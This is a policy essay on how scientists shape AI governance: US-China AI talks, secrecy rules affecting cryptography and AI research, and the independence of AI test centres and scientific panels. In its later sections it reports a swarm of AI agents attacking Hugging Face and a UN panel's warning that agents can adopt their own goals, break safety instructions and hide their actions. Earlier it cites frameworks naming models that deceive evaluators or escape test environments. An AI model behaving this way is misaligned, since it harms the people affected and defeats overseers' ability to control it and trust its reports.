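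Ministries competed for control of the new body, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations. The association launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the think tank that led the work on recommendation algorithms. Among the best-known people involved are the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the public policy specialist Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. The association is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan's contacts told him it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission.

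The experts got part of what they wanted, because China now has a body that can meet foreign safety institutes, but Sheehan doubts it has any power beyond what its members already had. He sees a wider pattern in which Chinese people who are best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while those with power have little experience of such talks or little wish to hold them.

The more important work on rules happens in a standards committee under the internet regulator. The third version of its AI safety framework lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check for safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and according to Zhao, Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a company while it trains a model.

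Chinese research on these dangers is also growing. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of papers on frontier model safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Companies have been slower to respond. Only five of the ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the previous year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

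### Did scientists bring the two governments together?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yao, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, attended the first, in Britain in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its designers about its abilities.

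Official talks have been rarer. The two governments met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but no comparable talks followed for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in May 2026. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during trade negotiations in America that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, set up the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two sides also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again before the end of November.

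The scientists had raised many of the topics. Bessent mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of biological and cyber weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he also said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel says in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unofficial meetings of experts helped identify the critical risks. Concordia AI counts 12 such series of talks between China and the West.

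But governments had other reasons to discuss these risks in 2026. The Cairo Review says the dialogue was on the agenda in May mainly because of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and by September company leaders were also giving public warnings. A government could therefore have arrived at much the same list without knowing about the scientists' meetings.

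Trade officials run the US-China AI talks, and it is unclear whether any scientist takes part. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not even say whether senior officials would attend the next session. Analysts also noted the lack of private companies at the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Two weeks before the September talks, American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models' abilities by training on their output. China called the charge groundless.

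The most concrete result so far concerns the military. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account was less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

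Experts may have helped make this possible, since some had spent years discussing AI and national security in unofficial talks. One American, R. David Edelman, had taken part for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But officials also had their own precedent, because Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

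The scientists also wanted much more than the governments have agreed to. A red line limits what companies and armies may build, whereas an incident channel only requires governments to answer a call. Kimmel points out that China did not take the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon dispute, although the two countries already had a crisis line. At the Shenzhen summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chinese officials fear that America will use safety rules to hold their country back.

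On this evidence, the scientists probably helped shape what the two governments discuss, but there is little sign that they caused the talks. That judgement could change if officials relied on the scientists' statements in the briefing papers they wrote before the May summit.

### Unusual access, for whose purposes?

The argument that Chinese scientists have unusual influence rests on some of them being close to power. Four of them won approval for a national programme in two days, Pan's group supplied the research topics for the 2017 plan, and professors draft parts of regulations. Wu Zhaohui, who represented China at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, was a vice-minister who had been an AI scientist. In America, by contrast, Trump's science council and the Super Intelligence Force include hardly any academics.

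Critics can still argue that scientists only help the Party pursue goals it has already chosen. Officials decide which experts to invite, and the experts who keep being invited presumably know which questions to avoid. Pan could suggest what kinds of AI China should develop, but the plan's purpose was national strength. The sociologists could improve delivery riders' conditions on paper, but they could not protect the riders who went on strike. As far as outsiders can tell, scientists have not campaigned publicly over Chinese AI policy in the way American physicists campaigned in 1945.

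The critics seem closer to the truth, but they separate ends from means too sharply. Deng's wish for a strong China did not by itself lead him to spend money on computers and robots. Scientists helped turn that broad aim into a programme, as Haas would expect. Experts have most influence of this kind when they offer the leadership more power or prestige. Scientists who want China to slow down or accept outside checks have a harder case to make, and so far they have obtained guidance and an association with little power of its own.

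The historical record also makes scientists' access to leaders look more effective than it probably is. The Party celebrates the 1986 letter and histories of Chinese technology routinely mention it, but nobody has published a list of the letters that leaders ignored.

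## How do secrecy and research-security rules limit outside experts?

Chinese officials reportedly stop scientists from travelling. American officials rarely do this, but they can limit what scientists outside government know. Two announcements about encryption in the same week of 2026 left outside experts in very different positions.

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company had already shown its findings to several cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, published its own assessment when the papers came out. It judged that Anthropic's attack would need more computing power than known attacks, so the standards in use were safe.

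Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to stronger encryption faster. The agencies did not explain what the companies had found. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that the discoveries were not the lattice findings, and that an official would not name the companies.

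Secrecy weakened outside experts in steps, starting when officials and companies restricted the information. Any cryptographer could look for a mistake in the lattice papers, but only a few people could check the other discoveries. Those few could not explain in public what they had seen, and everyone else had to guess. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly withholding discoveries of this kind. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes much of the early panic to people misreading Aaronson. Aaronson seems to have been broadly right, but an official could dismiss him by pointing out that he had not seen the evidence. An inside adviser can answer officials on equal terms, but may lose access for doing so, as Oppenheimer did.

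### The rules on secret research

Four American rules matter most for AI research:

| Rule | What it covers | How far it reaches into AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Secret contracts, but not a professor's own ideas |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapon design and the production of nuclear material, whoever works it out | A model's answer that revealed a weapon design, but not AI methods |
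| Export controls | Listed goods, software and technical knowledge | Chips and some models, but not research that its authors intend to publish |
| NSDD-189 | Federally funded research that scientists normally publish | Protects most university research, but not company research |

Under the Atomic Energy Act, knowledge about nuclear weapons is "born secret", whereas ordinary classification requires an official to decide that something is secret. A physicist who works out a bomb design without any government help has therefore created secret information and may not publish it.

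Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American laboratory may count as an export. Universities rely on an exemption for fundamental research, but they can lose it if they let a sponsor decide what they may publish. The exemption covers only information, so a laboratory could not use it to send controlled chips abroad.

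President Reagan issued NSDD-189 in September 1985 after almost a decade of argument. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American universities to improve its weapons. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), cites a 1982 study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

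The directive therefore keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, an agency must use classification, and it must consider whether to classify the research before it awards a grant. It should not fund a project as open research and then restrict the results under a lesser category of secrecy.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an article in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as something scientists had fought hard for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in it. The most obvious candidate for that loophole is the exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", since export controls rest on statutes.

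A bigger weakness today is that the directive leaves out proprietary research, which includes nearly all work on frontier models. A professor with a federal grant can publish her findings, but she may have no access to the system she most needs to study.

### Could the government classify AI research?

The US government would probably need a new law to classify AI research that it neither paid for nor controls. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency currently has this power. Courts now expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it regulates a question of great economic or political importance, and AI is surely one.

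A new law would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects academic research as well as political speech. An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. Mark and Scher interpret the test as whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

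The government has met this standard once in a case about born-secret knowledge. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the judge's decision.

AI also raises the question of whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed that his code was a form of expression, but the appeal never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. They doubt that courts would protect model weights, because nobody uses billions of numbers to explain an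 idea.

Mark and Scher support classifying some AI research, so their doubts about whether courts would allow it are more persuasive. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government better evidence, but a break-in at one company is still much less serious than irreparable damage to a nation.

### Fission papers in 1940

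Scientists have sometimes imposed secrecy on themselves. Szilard began asking physicists to withhold fission results in early 1939, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. The idea gained support after the war began. In 1940 American journals started sending sensitive papers to a committee of scientists, which could ask authors to delay publication. Authors who waited could still get credit later for being first.

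At least one withheld paper probably mattered. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. According to a history of classification by Arvin Quist, quoted by Mark and Scher, German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water. They never obtained enough of it for key experiments. If they had read the American result, they might have corrected their mistake.

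But secrecy can give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He could infer from the missing papers that the subject was important, though not how to build anything.

The physicists' arrangement was unusually favourable to them because they chose which papers to withhold, understood the reasons, and could expect to publish after the war. They lost control when the government took over the work that summer. AI researchers could also agree to withhold a dangerous method, but thousands of them would have to cooperate, and many work for competing companies.

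### Cryptographers and the NSA

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The NSA was used to little competition in cryptography. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that researchers who presented such work at international meetings might be breaking export law. He said he was writing as a private member.

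Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend Hellman more easily than it could defend his students, so Hellman presented their papers himself at a conference that October. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power to stop at least some papers, but he also agreed to talks. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

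Some researchers submitted papers and others ignored the system. The agency objected to few of the papers, and academic cryptography continued to grow. Its methods now protect online payments and private messages. By Dür's test, the cryptographers had considerable influence, because they turned a proposal for compulsory review into a request they could decline. But officials treated the compromise as a precedent. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested similar reviews in other fields, including computing.

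The NSA may find it easier to limit cryptography research today. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, cites a *New York Times* report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team coordinating closely with the NSA was to do any further work. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and by 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the story.

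If the report is accurate, the NSA did not need a new law or a court order. The First Amendment limits what officials can forbid, but it offers less protection when a company agrees to a request. An AI company has good reason to agree if it wants government contracts or permission to release its next model. In 2026 the NSA could go to two companies, whereas in 1977 it faced professors at many universities who needed to publish to advance their careers.

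Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, argues that more research is needed because testing encryption strengthens it (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). She co-founded a cryptography company, so she may have a commercial interest, but other specialists have good reason to share her view. Defenders cannot replace a weak method until they know it is weak, and a pause in American research does not stop anyone elsewhere from finding the same fault.

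### Scientists with Chinese ties

Security rules can also discourage scientists who have no secret information. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. One of them, MIT engineer Gang Chen, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022.

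*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could be too high for the whole group.

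The same study used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to track where scientists worked, and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China. Fear was probably only one cause, because Chinese universities were also offering better jobs and the pandemic had disrupted many people's plans.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, used a stronger design to study investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. They followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others, especially when citations were taken into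 account. The comparison helps rule out factors that affected all international work equally, but not those that affected only China, such as its stricter pandemic border controls.

Neither study is specifically about AI researchers. The effects could be larger in AI, where much of the work has military uses and American universities rely heavily on doctoral students from abroad. Scientists who avoid federal grants also become less likely to meet officials or sit on their panels, and those who fear an investigation have a reason not to criticise the government in public.

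### Visas, conferences and joint research since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. President Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome, so students could not easily tell which policy would apply.

NeurIPS, one of the largest academic AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly because some researchers could not get American visas. The second site let more people present their work, but researchers there could not easily talk to American officials or company scientists in San Diego.

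In September 2025 the House of Representatives also passed a defence bill that would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with certain institutions in China and other rival states. Negotiators removed the provision that December after universities objected. Academics can therefore still influence research-security rules, particularly when Congress debates them openly.

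Military interest in AI may bring further limits. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that governments may impose publication blackouts and travel restrictions because civilian AI is easy to adapt for weapons. They also fear that some university laboratories will have to work under classification rules. These are predictions, but the NSA's reported request suggests that officials are willing to intervene in research before publication.

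### What companies keep secret

Companies can keep their work secret without a national security reason. OpenAI left its GPT-4 model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. It did not mention classification, because trade secrecy and employment contracts are enough to keep such details private.

State secrecy and company secrecy affect outside experts differently. The government can prosecute someone who leaks a classified document, but its officials must answer to Congress and the courts. A company can usually only sue a researcher or end their access, but nobody has a general right to request its files. A company can also publish whenever it chooses, so pressure from customers or staff is more useful.

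Access to AI companies can limit independent evaluators' freedom to publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new outside evaluators, although the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI usually removes confidential information. When evaluators reported on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the evaluators said their main findings remained.

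AI companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who works for several of them could carry one company's methods to another. But information about how a model works often also explains why it is dangerous. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations, wide access to models and protection from retaliation by companies.

Government and company secrecy can also reinforce each other. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models by early August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. Neither officials nor companies have to publish the results, or even say which companies took part. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump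 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). CAISI has also stopped publishing. When a company announces that its model has been through government review, outside scientists cannot tell what the review required.

### The security case for restriction

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing the details of a weakness in the encryption that banks use, before the banks can change their systems, would mainly help thieves. Stolen model weights are hard to recover because a thief can make endless copies, and the thief could also remove the safeguards that the company added. A state that stole a frontier model would save most of the cost of developing one.

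American companies do not seem ready for this threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that specialists at a 2025 meeting said many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organisation guarding national secrets. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of five security levels devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND reserves the top two levels for defence against capable states.

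This is a strong argument for protecting weights and the details of working attacks, but a much weaker one for hiding test results or the rules of a government review. A scientist checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons needs to see how the testers measured this, but not the model's most dangerous answers. Restricting universities would also do little to prevent theft from companies, which hold the most valuable models.

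### Cleared reviewers and delayed publication

Governments could give more outside scientists access to secret evidence. For example, a panel of university cryptographers with security clearances could examine the NSA's findings and say publicly whether it agreed that the danger was limited. This might also help officials, since the specialists at the 2025 meeting complained that government had too few people who could understand what the companies were building.

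The public would still have to trust the panel, because its members could not show their evidence. They could at least publish how many of them disagreed. Like scientists advising a single national project, they would also need protections such as fixed terms, so that officials could not keep only the agreeable members.

Delayed publication is often better for dangerous technical details. Security researchers who find a fault in software already do this by telling the maker privately and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. Anthropic did something similar with its lattice papers, and outsiders could judge the result almost as soon as the public heard of it. But Anthropic chose which cryptographers to tell, and it might have been less open about an embarrassing finding.

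Encryption takes much longer to replace than ordinary software, so a 90-day limit would sometimes be too short. An agency could ask for more time, but it should have to give reasons and let someone else decide. Mark and Scher describe similar protections that courts expect when the government requires a licence for speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, a right to go to court and a burden of proof on the government. The 1981 cryptography compromise went further in one respect by giving the author the final say. That would be risky for a working attack on the banking system, but it seems reasonable for a paper that criticises how a company or agency tested its model.

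## Can official test centres and scientific panels stay independent?

Governments and AI companies both rely on specialists to tell them whether a system is dangerous, and both may dislike the answer. A test centre or scientific panel can safely give an unwelcome answer if it meets four conditions. The first is secure funding, so that nobody can cut its budget after a bad result. The second is that the people it judges do not control its appointments. The third is access to the models, including unreleased ones where necessary. The fourth is freedom to publish without permission, which lets other scientists check its findings and makes them harder for officials to ignore.

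The main bodies met these conditions to very different degrees in December 2026:

| Body | Funding | Appointments | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year from the government | The administration hires and dismisses its leaders | Voluntary agreements with companies | Has stopped publishing evaluations |
| UK AISI | About eight times as much, mostly from the government | The government | Voluntary agreements with companies | Publishes some results |
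| International AI Safety Report | The British government | Britain chose the chair, who chose the writers | None of its own | The writers control the content |
| UN scientific panel | UN resources and voluntary donations | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None of its own | Needs no UN approval |
| EU scientific panel | Depends on the European Commission | The Commission | Can ask the Commission to demand information | Sends formal warnings to the Commission |
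| Company-paid evaluators | The company they judge | The company | Potentially the best, but the company can end it | The company may restrict it |

None of these bodies meets all four conditions. A body can also be independent of companies without being independent of the state. CAISI's staff work for the American government, so they are poorly placed to judge its AI policy, but they may be able to judge a model from OpenAI. A private firm that OpenAI pays may be able to judge the government's policy but is poorly placed to judge OpenAI's models.

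### The American test centre since 2023

Academics had a fairly large role in the American centre at first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order from President Biden. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reports that the leaders named in April 2024 included Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, and Adam Russell of the University of Southern California. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, became head of AI safety. More than 200 organisations, including universities and unions, joined a consortium to support the institute.

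Biden's order had also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

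MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the renamed centre's tasks. The centre was to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, compare American systems with those of rival states, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last task could conflict with the testing, because the centre might hesitate to publish a finding that gave a foreign regulator a reason to act.

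Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argues that the centre turned away from academics and civil society when it became industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also describes how NIST proposed a working group on society and technology at a workshop in November 2023, which later became a group on safety and security. So the narrowing towards security began under Biden, although Trump took it much further.

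By 2026 the centre was struggling to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. When the Associated Press investigated in November, the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. The centre received $10 million a year.

The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may want a stronger test centre because a respected official test could reassure customers and spare the company from having to satisfy several different regulators.

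### Moving the testers closer to the president

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

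Both reports rely on anonymous sources. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, while the Associated Press cited two former officials who knew about the discussions. The two accounts are fairly consistent. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The case for this arrangement is reasonable. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Supporters also think closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI has a part in the government's framework for testing models before companies deploy them, and a test result is not much use if it reaches officials after they have approved a release. President Eisenhower's science committee benefited from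 the same kind of access.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Nobody has shown that it has done so, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because they no longer see the evaluations. Kratsios also helps run the Genesis Mission, which relies on AI companies as partners, so he has reason to want good relations with the firms whose models the centre tests.

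Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The change he describes is roughly what securitisation theory predicts, and it happened without any law taking powers away from the test centre.

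CAISI could keep the benefits of working closely with the White House without keeping its results secret. It could send them there first and publish them after a fixed delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Most of Eisenhower's advisers could return to university jobs if they fell out with him, but CAISI's employees would risk their main income, so they need a published rule on releasing results more than his advisers did.

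### The British institute

Britain also founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which makes it roughly $80 million a year, even though most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American. A larger budget can pay for more testers and computing power, but the government could still cut it.

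The institute recruited from both universities and companies. Its early research leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford. Such recruits know how companies build models and where the weaknesses are likely to be. Some may also expect to work for those companies again, which gives them a reason not to antagonise them.

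The British institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on companies' cooperation, as its American counterpart does. It can still influence their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had changed some of its protections against biological misuse after the institute's testers found ways around them. OpenAI decided which changes to make, and the testers did not influence whether it released its products.

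According to Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, the institute's Alignment Project had £27 million from government, industry and charitable partners by February 2026 and was supporting 60 research projects. The programme pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Industry money lets it fund more academics, and paying for research is different from paying for a test. But the institute would be in an awkward position if it came to depend on contributions from companies whose models it evaluates.

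Car safety regulators are in a much stronger position than AI test centres. The Associated Press points out that American government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. Anyone can buy a car to test, but a tester who wants to examine an unreleased AI model, or a released one with its safeguards switched off, has to ask the company for access.

Testers also need to see more than a model's answers. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation and is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that only checked for the correct booking would pass the agent even if it had made a serious mistake along the way. Testers can catch such mistakes only with a record of every step the agent took, so an agreement that gives them access to a model but not to its records may be of limited use.

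### The International AI Safety Report

The British government also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Kahl says Bengio had authority over its scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. Bengio's last documented term ended on 31 March 2026.

Thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated advisers to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The advisers could comment, but the writers had the final say. The report recommends no particular policy and binds no government, so governments have had little reason to dispute its wording.

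This arrangement protected the writers from officials by giving Bengio, the report's chair, a great deal of control. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the research institute he founded. The report needed writers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. The government assessed possible conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but did not publish the assessment. When asked about this in the House of Lords, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that the assessment had taken place.

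Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the project gave a grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government told the Lords that the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund. It did not say which interests the board's members had declared or whether any had stood aside. Kahl raises these issues as questions for the institutions rather than accusations against Bengio, which seems fair. The grant went to LawZero's staff costs and overheads, and the government announced the project publicly.

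Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and sits on the EU's. Governments have good reason to want him, since he is one of the world's most distinguished computer scientists. But if panels he helped to lead agree with each other, a minister may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. No institution can supervise all his roles, but each could check how his other roles affect the job it gives him.

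### The UN panel

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), allows no more than two members from any one country or employer and bars UN employees.

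The General Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

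Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine claimed that this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without voting against the rest.

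Governments have less power over what the panel writes. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The panel's leaders must update the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to its members' views, but the resolution gives governments no right to edit a report. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers.

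*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains how this difference arose. Its author, Oweke, negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed this. The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's own leaders to write its procedures.

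This gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC and lets it work much faster. It must report every year, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. But a government that helped approve a climate report would find it awkward to reject it later, and no government is committed to the AI panel's findings in that way. At the February vote, Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules.

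The resolution also limits the panel's influence. The panel may issue "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" reports on existing research, but it may not cover military AI. It presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that cannot make binding rules. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's future in 2027. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have some reason not to offend too many governments, even though no government can rewrite the panel's work.

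The UN Scientific Panel on AI has shown that it is willing to criticise a named company. On 21 September 2026 it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief says the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict that humans would lose control of AI, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

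The panel released the brief unedited so that it would be ready when world leaders gathered in New York. Oweke notes that these short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also has no right to inspect companies' systems, so it must rely on what they and their evaluators disclose. American opposition makes this weakness worse, because the US government is unlikely to press American companies to help a panel it voted against.

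### The complaint about conflicts of interest

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Byline Times, a British publication, appears to be the only outlet to have reported the ties or the acknowledgement, so both still need confirmation.

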